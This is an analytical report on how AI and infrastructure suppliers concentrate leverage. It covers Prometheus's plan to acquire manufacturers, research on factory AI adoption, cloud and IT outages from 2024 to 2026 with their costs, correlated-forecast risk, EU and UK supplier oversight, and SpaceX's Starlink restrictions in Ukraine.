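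A rocket company needs thousands of pages of technical documents to get a launch approved, and Blue Origin already uses language models hosted by Amazon to speed up this paperwork, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The regulator still has to read the application and may ask for more tests.

A manufacturer also needs *tooling*, the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape and hold each part. Toolmakers have to cut these from metal and adjust them until the parts come out right, and a late design change can mean starting again. An aerospace buyer normally approves a supplier's process as well as the finished part, so moving a casting to another foundry can require new tests even if the drawing is unchanged. The best foundries may also have committed their capacity under long contracts, so a buyer that used AI to find a better alloy in an afternoon could still wait a year to have parts cast.

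These delays vary widely between products. A maker of simple industrial valves faces few of them and could benefit from faster design within months. A chip designer has to wait for the factory to return working samples. Jet engines and many defence products face some of the longest delays, and defence buyers run long trials of their own. The reported acquisition plan covers chips, defence and aerospace, where faster design by itself would help least.

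### What happened in factories that adopted AI

Evidence from ordinary factories is less favorable to AI than the suppliers' trials. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a 2025 paper by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, uses Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It finds that firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, by 1.33 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as size, age and computer equipment. Firms that choose AI may have been doing better to begin with, which would hide some of the loss. Correcting for this raised the estimated loss to as much as 60 percentage points.

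The two estimates differ so widely that the size of the loss is very uncertain, but both show a loss. Adopters also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut jobs, which suggests that the loss came from reorganising production. Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning established practices for managing production.

Firms that adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, so adopters may have to accept early losses to gain later. However, this comparison includes only firms that survived, so it exaggerates the benefit if some adopters went bankrupt because their AI projects failed. The surveys also mostly cover technology from before the rise of large language models. An agent that writes and tests a machine's control code could be cheaper to introduce, but the plant would still have to change its routines and train its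 staff.

Large companies seem to gain more from AI. In the 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Tania Babina and colleagues used résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists US listed companies employed between 2010 and 2018. Companies that invested one standard deviation more in AI increased their sales by about 20 percent more over those eight years. Most of the growth occurred in companies that were already large. The growth came from new products, with no clear rise in output per worker. The study covers the whole economy and the companies chose how much to invest, so it is only moderately good evidence about factories.

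Both studies measured how the firms that used AI fared, and neither shows how much their AI suppliers earned. The results suggest that AI may concentrate an industry even if many suppliers compete to sell it, because a large manufacturer can absorb a few bad years and spread the cost of reorganising over more output. The bad years and reorganisation costs also give a wealthy buyer of factories an advantage over a small family-owned plant that can't borrow enough to survive the transition.

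Robot trials give more exact numbers, but for a narrower range of work. If the 96 percent success rate in Google DeepMind's 2026 trial at Mercedes-Benz applies to each part, a humanoid robot handling 1,000 parts in a shift would fail 40 times. If a person needed one minute to fix each failure, the robot would take up 40 minutes of human time per shift, so one worker could look after several robots. A dropped part that stopped the whole line would cost far more. The success rate also doesn't measure how the robot compared with a worker on speed or cost. Figure AI's robot worked at BMW for ten months, which is better evidence of endurance, but its job was very repetitive.

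Mercedes-Benz owned the production line and Google owned the model, so neither could have run the trial alone. A competing carmaker could ask Google for the same model or try another company's robot. Many manufacturers may therefore soon be able to buy the capability shown in the trial, which would help consumers more than it would help any one carmaker get ahead.

### Rivals and the cost of catching up

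Prometheus's rivals include Siemens, Autodesk and Dassault Systèmes, which sell the design software engineers already use, and Synopsys, a maker of chip-design tools that bought the simulation company Ansys in 2025 for about $35 billion. Autodesk's neural networks generate new variants of an existing component, for example in a different material. Bajaj told CNBC that Prometheus would not make computer-aided design obsolete, because such systems hold the official record of products like aircraft and jet engines. Companies that sell these systems can add an AI tool without asking customers to move those records, whereas Prometheus has to connect to its competitors' products or persuade engineers to stop using them.

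Nvidia sells chips for large simulations and software for training surrogate models. The start-ups P-1 AI and Neural Concept work on engineering design. Periodic Labs, another start-up, raised $300 million in its first funding round to discover materials with robotic laboratories. Bezos has personally invested in Periodic Labs, so he has a stake in both Prometheus and another company in its market. Manufacturers such as GE Aerospace build tools from their own records.

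Among Prometheus's rivals, Chinese manufacturers have the most factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, or 54 percent of all those installed worldwide that year. Each robot can produce data about real production if its owner collects it. China also has strong open-weight models that its manufacturers can adapt without permission from an American company. A Chinese carmaker or battery company can try a new process in its own plants on a scale that Prometheus could match only by buying factories or working with many customers.

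How fast these rivals could copy Prometheus depends on Nadeau's distinction. If its advantage lies in an agent that uses existing simulators, any company with a strong general model and a licence for the simulators could try to build one. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) describes an Amazon system in which AI agents work with the tools that engineers use to design and test chips. Amazon says the system helped to produce a circuit that was almost 30 percent more energy efficient. The figure covers only one circuit, but Amazon got the result without Prometheus. Amazon also released an open-weight model, Ergo, which other companies may modify and build into their products. Ergo is made for coding and professional work, so an engineering company would have to adapt it.

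A model that learned physics from unusual data would be harder to reproduce. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Observer that data from the physical world could protect Prometheus from companies that train on the internet. This is plausible for data from real machines, but much less so for synthetic data, which anyone with similar simulators and enough compute can generate. The manufacturers that own the scarce real data can also sell it to several AI companies or keep it. Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus's data distinguished it from other companies, yet said in the interview with Hoffman that protecting its position was the last thing on his mind because the work was so difficult. That difficulty delays Prometheus as well as its competitors.

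Selling the tools also helps rivals copy them, because customers could train another model on the designs the tools produce unless contracts and monitoring prevent it. Prometheus could avoid this by keeping the tools for factories it controls, but it would give up the revenue and test results that outside customers would bring. Bezos has said the market is too large for a "walled garden" and that Prometheus must work with thousands of companies.

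If Prometheus does get ahead, its lead may not last as long as it takes to develop a product. Leads in general AI models have lasted about a year, while the GE9X engine spent four years in testing. If two engine makers obtained equally good AI a year apart, the second might finish its engine only a year after the first. A year can still matter in aerospace, because an airline that chooses an engine may operate it for decades and buy parts and repairs from the same manufacturer. The company that owned the certificate and the contracts would then have a lasting lead in engines, even if its lead in AI was temporary.

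### The plan to buy manufacturers

This gives the owner of an AI company a strong reason to want factories. Bezos told CNBC in June 2026 that Prometheus "may buy parts of companies" that could benefit from its technology, and would help them improve their processes. He said the plan was unfinished and was reluctant to compare it to private equity. In November he said that Prometheus would invest in some of the businesses that use its tools, to share in their gains. These statements are compatible with Prometheus taking small minority stakes.

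The Daily Upside's *Getting Physical* cites a Financial Times report that a separate holding company would buy stakes in industrial, engineering, design and manufacturing firms that AI might disrupt. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that this fund hoped to raise up to $100 billion. Documents connected to the fund called it a "manufacturing transformation vehicle" and listed chipmaking, defence and aerospace among its targets. Hoffman reported in June that Bezos and Bajaj had been raising money to buy large industrial companies or build competitors from scratch, though they declined to discuss it. None of these accounts names a manufacturer that the fund has bought or shows that it has raised the $100 billion.

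Buying a company gives an investor more power over it than buying a small stake. A 10 percent shareholder in a valve company gets a tenth of the dividends, but only an owner with a majority of the votes can decide alone to close a plant, change its products or drop a customer. If Bezos acquired only small stakes, he would be investing in manufacturing much as others do. If he controlled several companies, he could decide which plants got the best tools first and cut their competitors off from supplies or customers.

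Even $100 billion is small compared with global manufacturing, which accounts for about $17 trillion of economic activity a year. If each dollar bought a dollar of annual output, the fund would control about 0.6 percent of the total. Borrowing could let it buy more, but nowhere near the scale of the industrial explosion that some writers on AI expect. It could gain far more influence by buying companies that perform a narrow production step many products share, such as casting turbine blades, which few foundries have the skills and approvals to do.

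Hoffman compares the planned portfolio to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which made a similar purchase in 2016 when it bought Precision Castparts, a leading maker of castings for jet engines, for about $37 billion including debt. In 2020, after the pandemic had cut air travel, Berkshire wrote down the value of Precision Castparts by about $10 billion. Owning a scarce step in aerospace did not protect Berkshire from a fall in demand, and better design tools would not have restored it.

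Bezos may also have to pay much of the benefit to the factories' sellers. Suppose a plant earns $10 million a year and AI would raise this to $15 million. If only Bezos knew that, he could pay a price based on $10 million and keep the extra profit. Once the tools are on sale, the plant's owner can buy them directly or hold out for a price that reflects the higher profit. Bezos would do best by buying before the technology is proven, but that is also when the risk that it doesn't work is greatest. Other investors may compete for the same assets. For example, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for about $5.4 billion.

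Governments can block some of these purchases. Sacra reports that sovereign wealth funds from the Middle East and Singapore have been in talks to invest in Prometheus. If such funds also helped to buy an American defence supplier and gained influence over it or access to its technology, the deal could face a US national-security review. A majority purchase could also need approval from competition authorities. But regulators would review each deal separately, so an owner might gain control over many steps of production through a series of purchases in different markets without any single purchase being blocked.

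## How infrastructure operators come to depend on a few suppliers

How much an infrastructure operator depends on an AI supplier varies with the job the AI does.

### What happens when the AI stops

| Job | Example | If the AI becomes unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicting tomorrow's demand for electricity | Staff use an older method and keep more power plants in reserve |
| Maintenance | Choosing which railway track to inspect first | Crews inspect on a fixed timetable |
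| Cyber defence | Spotting intruders on a phone company's network | The network runs with less protection |
| Advice to control rooms | Suggesting which power lines to shut off during a wildfire | Operators decide without it, more slowly |
| Direct control | Adjusting the chlorine dose at a waterworks | Simpler controls or staff take over, or the plant stops |

Jobs near the bottom of the table generally create more dependence, because people have less time to step in. Cyber defence can create more dependence than its position in the table suggests. Security software needs deep access to a computer to catch intruders, so a faulty update can disable the computer as well as its protection.

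The alternatives in the table work only while staff still know how to use them.

There appear to be no public figures on how many infrastructure operators use AI for each job. PJM's tool for processing grid applications and the wildfire tool that a US national laboratory is testing with Amazon both leave decisions to people, but two examples can't show how widely AI controls infrastructure directly. Researchers can study dependence through outages of the cloud, security and network services that operators already use, because these outages cut off many customers at once.

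### The CrowdStrike failure of 2024

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed some of its customers' Windows computers. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) lists aviation, emergency services, finance, healthcare and retail among the industries the crashes disrupted. CrowdStrike issued a fix the same day, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time, and some customers needed days to recover.

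The CrowdStrike outage crashed 8.5 million devices, under 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). Parametrix, a company that insures against outages, estimated that the failure disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list, and cost them about $5.4 billion (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). A count of devices would have made CrowdStrike look like a minor supplier, because it ignores how much work stops when each device crashes.

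Power companies fared much better. Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart (2024) found in *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* that no electric utility suffered physical effects and few had computer problems. Grid operators in the Midwest and New York told Public Power Current that their grids were running normally.

A commentary on Energy Central credits US reliability rules with helping utilities get through the CrowdStrike outage. The rules require utilities to test updates like CrowdStrike's before installing them and to practise switching to a backup control centre every year. This explanation is plausible, but the outage alone can't confirm it, because control computers that never ran CrowdStrike's software would have kept working without any rule. The testing rule would also protect a utility less well against a faulty AI model in a supplier's data centre. The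 supplier can change that model without the utility installing anything, unless their contract lets the utility stay on a version it has tested.

### Three cloud failures in 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Customers reach the database through a list of network addresses, and Amazon runs several copies of the program that updates this list, in case one fails. One copy ran late and overwrote the current list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

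Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the systems that start new servers then failed under the backlog. Servers already running kept working. Some customers in other parts of the world couldn't sign in because they still depended on Virginia, even though they kept their data elsewhere.

The risk-analysis firm CyberCube counted about 70,000 organisations disrupted by the AWS outage and expected insurers to pay between $38 million and $581 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). The fifteenfold range shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Parametrix put the total loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). By Parametrix's estimates, the CrowdStrike failure cost the Fortune 500 alone at least eight times as much as the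 AWS outage cost US companies. One likely reason is that Amazon could repair its system once for everybody, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own machines.

On 29 October a mistaken settings change disrupted the service that directs web traffic to Microsoft's Azure cloud (InfoQ, 2025). The disruption took more than eight hours to fix. Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) lists Alaska Airlines' check-in system and the phone company Vodafone UK among those affected. About 12 percent of the 7,000 or more technology providers that Parametrix monitors had problems, about a third as many as during the AWS outage. Parametrix attributes the difference to the number of services that depend on Amazon's Virginia region. Market share can't explain most of it, because Amazon's share of the world cloud market is only about a third larger than Microsoft's.

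The third failure involved a machine-learning model. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their traffic, uses one to judge whether each visitor is a person or a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November a database change filled the model's input file with duplicate entries. The file exceeded a size limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked within six. The Week's *Blackouts* mentions ChatGPT and the New Jersey transit authority's app among the services that went down. The model did not malfunction, and an oversized file could have crashed a program that used no AI.

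### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours from 12 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect on the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. The defect was triggered when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had taken some servers offline, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the rest, and North American use was at its daily peak. As servers failed, the system sent their work to the others, which then failed too. More than 80 percent had stopped responding within two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports.

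The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that radar and communications had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the cost in the billions of dollars, according to *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (Protos, 2026).

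One contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates the network that failed. While it was installing a router in Arkansas, a flood of messages from there overwhelmed older equipment. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Duffy blames how L3Harris configured one of them. According to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026), the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, testified that a technician forced the installation through without knowing that a fibre line was faulty.

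L3Harris had still not given the government its logs from the outage by 2 December, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy told senators that he couldn't compel the company to hand over the logs because it owned them, although he had not seen the exact wording of the contract (Attack of the Fanboy, *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*). His department has asked its inspector general to investigate, an option that a private waterworks with a similar contract would not have.

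JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures on 16 or 17 November. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that so many failures were statistically unlikely to be pure coincidence and suggested a shared cause, such as a vendor or AI.

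That argument depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently at an average of one a week, a year has about a 3 percent chance of containing a week with six or more. At an average of two a week, the chance is 58 percent. Journalists also look harder for outages after a big one, which makes any cluster seem larger. The explanations published so far describe different faults in different systems, and Microsoft's final report ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

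AI may have contributed indirectly. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems failed to restart afterwards. If he is right, AI can cause outages even at organisations that don't use it, because the flaws it helps find can force many of them to update their systems at the same time.

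### When several operators fail together

In most outages so far, the service has stopped responding, which customers notice quickly. An AI model can also keep responding but give wrong answers, and operators who share it may then make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose that each of n neighbouring grid operators makes a typical error of e megawatts when forecasting demand. The typical error for the whole region is

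e × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two operators' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With ten operators and errors of 500 megawatts, unrelated mistakes largely cancel out and leave a regional error of about 1,580 megawatts. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 3,710, and with identical mistakes it reaches 5,000. An operator that runs short can usually buy power from a neighbour, but not if the neighbour's copy of the model has missed the same heatwave.

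A shared model may still be worthwhile if it is much more accurate. In this example, it would have to cut each operator's typical error from 500 to 158 megawatts to make up for the regional effect of identical mistakes. But each operator sees only its own forecasts, so it would welcome a cut to 300 megawatts. The extra regional risk therefore gives no single operator a strong reason to choose a different model.

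Cloudflare's outage included a silent error of this kind. Websites on its newer system displayed error pages, but those on the older system kept running while the bot detector gave every visitor a score of zero. Sites on the older system that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, while those that didn't use it were unaffected.

Buying from a second supplier protects an operator only against faults that the two suppliers don't share. Suppose each AI supplier is unavailable 1 percent of the time because of its own faults, and each cloud 0.5 percent of the time. If all these faults are independent, the operator is without AI for the following share of the year:

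| Arrangement | Time without AI | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1.5% | 131 |
| Two suppliers on the same cloud | 0.51% | 45 |
| Two suppliers on separate clouds | 0.022% | 2 |

When suppliers share a cloud, cloud failures account for nearly all of the remaining 45 hours, and adding a third or fourth supplier would barely reduce that total.

Suppliers can also depend on the same source of data. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell connectors that let their models search a customer's Microsoft email and calendar. Both connectors returned errors during Microsoft's outage, so a company that had bought the two in case one failed would have had trouble with each.

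A backup also needs spare capacity. If a supplier with 60 percent of a market fails and all its customers switch to a supplier with the other 40 percent, the second supplier faces two and a half times its normal load. Microsoft's servers failed one after another for much the same reason. An operator could reserve capacity or keep an open-weight model on its own computers, as long as staff test it regularly.

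Switching suppliers can even require help from the one that has failed. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers couldn't log in to its control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was also down. To switch in an emergency, an operator needs to be able to redirect its traffic without going through the supplier.

### Who supervises the suppliers

Banks and insurers have the same problem, and both the European Union and the United Kingdom now supervise some of their technology suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. In November 2025 they named 19, including cloud, data-centre and network companies,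 according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Similar registers for power grids and waterworks would provide much of the missing information about how they use AI.

Supervision was due to begin in 2026 with about 30 staff, fewer than two for each supplier, and financial firms remain responsible for their own risks (PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). A team that small can question a supplier about its backups and recovery plans, but it can hardly check the software of a company the size of Amazon.

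Britain took five years to bring the first suppliers under its regime for critical third parties. HM Treasury (2024) traces the regime to a Bank of England committee's 2021 warning that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability. Parliament passed the law in 2023. The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury designated the first ones in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). At this pace, a regulator could end up designating a leading AI developer after its customers had moved to another.

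The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the four companies as the British arms or European affiliates of Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Google and Microsoft supply both AI and cloud services, but the first list includes no specialist AI developer, though more designations may follow.

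Both regimes have so far listed suppliers and begun to supervise them, but it is too early to tell whether they make outages rarer or shorter. Microsoft's email failed four months after Britain designated the company, but the defect dated from the month oversight began. The British regime also covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, which may not include email.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which agencies from seven countries issued together, advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure on using AI in industrial control systems. The American Hospital Association (2025) summarises its four principles as understanding the risks of AI, assessing the business case for using it, setting up governance and testing, and building in safety and security. CISA warns that a model can drift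 as conditions change, so that it no longer represents a plant's equipment accurately, and that AI can bypass safety procedures. The document is guidance and sets no penalty for operators that ignore it.

The EU and UK financial regimes don't cover the services that suppliers provide to power, water, transport or communications operators. If one cloud company serves a bank and a waterworks, British financial supervisors can examine its service to the bank but not to the waterworks, as HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) makes clear. These other sectors have their own rules, but rules like the US grid's testing requirement bind the operator rather than its supplier. After the 2025 outages, advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to review the cloud market and critical infrastructure's dependence on it, according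 to CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*. An operator can't do that review itself because it doesn't know which other operators rely on the same supplier.

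## SpaceX: launch, satellites and AI under one shareholder

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has acknowledged restricting a satellite service that an army depended on in wartime, whereas nobody has shown that a supplier caused any of those outages on purpose. SpaceX also launches about nine in ten American orbital rockets and rents computers to two leading AI developers. Its record therefore helps to distinguish the leverage AI gives a company from the leverage older kinds of infrastructure give it.

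### The company and its controlling shareholder

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, which already owned the social network X. In June it sold shares to the public at $135 each, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026:

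| Segment | Main business | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" | Renting out data centres; Grok models; X | $7.56 billion | 52% |
| Connectivity | Starlink satellite internet | $5.25 billion | 36% |
| Space | Launches and spacecraft | $1.77 billion | 12% |

AI brought in the most revenue, but connectivity earned $2.37 billion of the company's $2.79 billion operating profit. Launch looks small in the table because the figures exclude the flights SpaceX makes for itself, which deployed its Starlink network of more than 11,000 satellites.

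Starshield is the version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. It has extra encryption and some dedicated satellites, but can also use the ordinary Starlink network, according to NDTV's *SpaceX Starshield Satellite*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Starshield won more than $6 billion in multiyear US contracts in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from the Space Force.

Musk holds about 82 percent of SpaceX's votes, based on the post-listing figure in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nearly all his votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. He would keep control of the board even if his share of all votes fell below half, as long as he still held most of the Class B votes.

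Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and that shareholders must take their claims to arbitration. Investors who thought cutting off a customer had damaged the company could therefore not replace him or take the case to court.

### Starlink in Ukraine from 2022 to 2025

Starlink terminals reached Ukraine two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and replaced communications that Russia had destroyed or jammed. Later that year, Ukraine's military asked SpaceX to switch on the service near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for a drone attack on Russia's Black Sea fleet. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to *Debate About Nationalizing Starlink Beginning to Bubble Up, From Left and Right* (Keith, 2026).

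*The Musk factor* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) recounts that Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had turned off a working service to stop the attack, but later said this was based on mistaken information. US sanctions had restricted trade with Crimea since Russia seized it in 2014, so coverage may originally have been off to comply with the law. Musk said in that statement that he kept it off because of the risk of escalation.

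In a 2025 Reuters investigation, published in Mint as *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, three people familiar with the order said that Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage near Kherson around 30 September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking land there. They believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Staff switched off at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian official blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

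In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had asked Ukraine to stop using Starlink to control drones. That July the US Defense Department took over the cost of the service in Ukraine, and by the end of 2024 Poland had supplied 24,400 terminals. Despite this funding, it remained unclear who could switch the service off. In February 2025 Reuters reported that a US envoy, Keith Kellogg, had warned Ukraine that it could lose Starlink unless it agreed to a deal on critical minerals. Musk called the report false. If it was accurate, the US government was using Ukraine's dependence on a private company as leverage.

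### The speed limit of autumn 2026

On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection when the drones flew faster than about 160 km/h, and in some cases at only 80 km/h. סרוגים's *מאסק מפנה אצבע מאשימה לטראמפ* reports that Ukraine received no warning. The limit hampered the interceptor drones that chase Russia's Shahed attack drones, some of which are jet-powered. Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told reporters that his unit had lost drones and that some missions had failed.

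Musk wrote on 14 October that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits are "decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS". The White House, the State Department and the Pentagon denied ordering any limits, according to Newsbeast's *Εξακολουθούν να παρατηρούνται περιορισμοί στο Starshield*. Two American officials and a Western official, all anonymous, told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, while other anonymous officials suggested a technical fault. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order himself.

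President Trump said he had told Musk to "put it back". Service partly recovered on 22 October, and two days later Ukraine's defence minister reported stable connections at speeds above 400 km/h. When asked who had ordered the restrictions, Trump replied, "I wouldn't tell you if I did know", according to KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026).

On 24 October Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had restricted Starlink, its civilian service, saying Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using it for offensive strikes. He still attributed the Starshield limits to the government. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, replied that commercial terminals in Ukraine already stopped working at 70 to 90 km/h and did not work over Russia, so they could not guide such strikes. The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026) reports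 both statements.

Ukraine put the cut-off speed at 161 km/h, or 100 miles per hour. An equipment failure would be unlikely to produce such a round number, so somebody had probably set a limit. The limit may still have been applied to Ukraine's military terminals by mistake. Starshield can use the Starlink network, so a change aimed at commercial accounts might have affected military ones too, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

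In mid-November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the limit had returned along the entire front line. A SpaceX official replied that nothing had changed, according to Bellini's *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*. The Pentagon also denied that any limits existed, although the company and the government had blamed each other in October. Ukraine's senior diplomat in Washington insisted that the limits were in force, according to UA.News' *For the seventh day in a row, the Pentagon and SpaceX have*.

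### The disputed report about Iran

On 28 November, The Washington Post reported that Iran had twice used Starlink without permission against American forces after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February. The newspaper's two sources said Musk was furious when he found out. 444.hu's *Elon Muskék tagadják, hogy Irán a Starlinket használta az amerikaiak elleni támadásokhoz* (2026) summarises the report and SpaceX's reply that it "never happened". The Pentagon said it had no record of the military report the newspaper cited, according to JNS's *SpaceX denies Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces* (2026). Trump would not rule out that Iran had used the service.

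SpaceX is not accused of withholding anything in this case. Starlink has no licence to operate in Iran, but the service works there, and the Trump administration reportedly smuggled in 6,000 terminals after a crackdown on protesters (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX denied Iran used Starlink to attack the U.S*). SpaceX can cut off a place or a terminal, but if the Iranian military obtained some of these terminals, the company would have had trouble telling soldiers from protesters, and switching off the whole country would have hurt both.

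The Washington Post also reported that the US military had used Starshield to guide attack drones while on a cheaper service plan meant for ground use. That would be a commercial dispute between SpaceX and its main military customer. A 100-mile-per-hour limit would suit a plan for ground vehicles, but nothing published connects this dispute to the restrictions in Ukraine.

### Refusals, faults and unknown causes

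| Episode | Kind | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Refusal to extend service; sanctions may also have applied | Musk | Musk confirms the refusal |
| Kherson, 2022 | Alleged shutdown | Musk, according to three people | SpaceX denies it |
| Starlink in Ukraine, October 2026 | Restriction for an alleged breach of terms | SpaceX | Musk confirms the restriction; Ukraine disputes the breach |
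| Starshield in Ukraine, October 2026 | Unknown cause | Unknown | Musk and the government contradict each other |
| Starshield in Ukraine, November 2026 | Unknown cause | Unknown | SpaceX and the Pentagon deny any limit |
| Iran, 2026 | Alleged unauthorised use | Iranian users, if it happened | SpaceX denies it |

In the two episodes Musk confirms, he used his control to veto military operations he disapproved of. A customer who knows he can do this may change its plans to account for it, even without being threatened. None of these episodes is an established technical fault or a clear case of sanctions compliance, and SpaceX did not publicly demand anything in return for service.

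Trump's intervention is some evidence that a government can check the company. But the limits lasted more than a week, and he reportedly got them lifted by asking Musk personally. A government that Musk did not support might have had more trouble doing so.

### Launch as leverage over satellite competitors

Companies that want to compete with Starlink need rockets, and the leading launch supplier, SpaceX, owns Starlink. Keith reports that Starlink missions made up about 79 percent of Falcon 9 launches in 2026, and that several competing spacecraft companies had learned that launches were fully booked through 2028 or 2029.

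SpaceX flew 165 Falcon 9 missions in 2025. At that pace, a 79 percent share for Starlink leaves about 35 flights a year for everyone else, including NASA and the Space Force. A hypothetical competitor launching 1,500 satellites, 25 per rocket, would need 60 flights, which is all the flights not used by Starlink for about 21 months. During that time, Starlink would keep signing up the competitor's potential customers.

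A full launch schedule doesn't prove that SpaceX is shutting out competitors. SpaceX built the rockets, and any company would prioritize a use that earns more than selling the launch. But as with slowed AI services, outsiders can't easily tell this apart from deliberate delay. SpaceX would lose launch fees by turning competitors away, but those fees are small compared with the $5.25 billion a quarter it earns from connectivity. It therefore has a strong incentive to delay competitors that have no other way to reach orbit, and a weaker one where Blue Origin or another company could take the contract.

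### Renting computers to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX has many more AI chips than its own models need. Musk expects to use perhaps 10 percent of the company's compute to train Grok, according to *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* (Lange, 2026). In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after an initial period at a lower rate. Either company could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

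Google followed in June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total, and could withdraw if SpaceX failed to provide the promised Nvidia chips by the end of September, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

Anthropic has since enlarged its order. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that its commitments could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. In the third quarter, one customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX didn't name the customer in its filing, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic.

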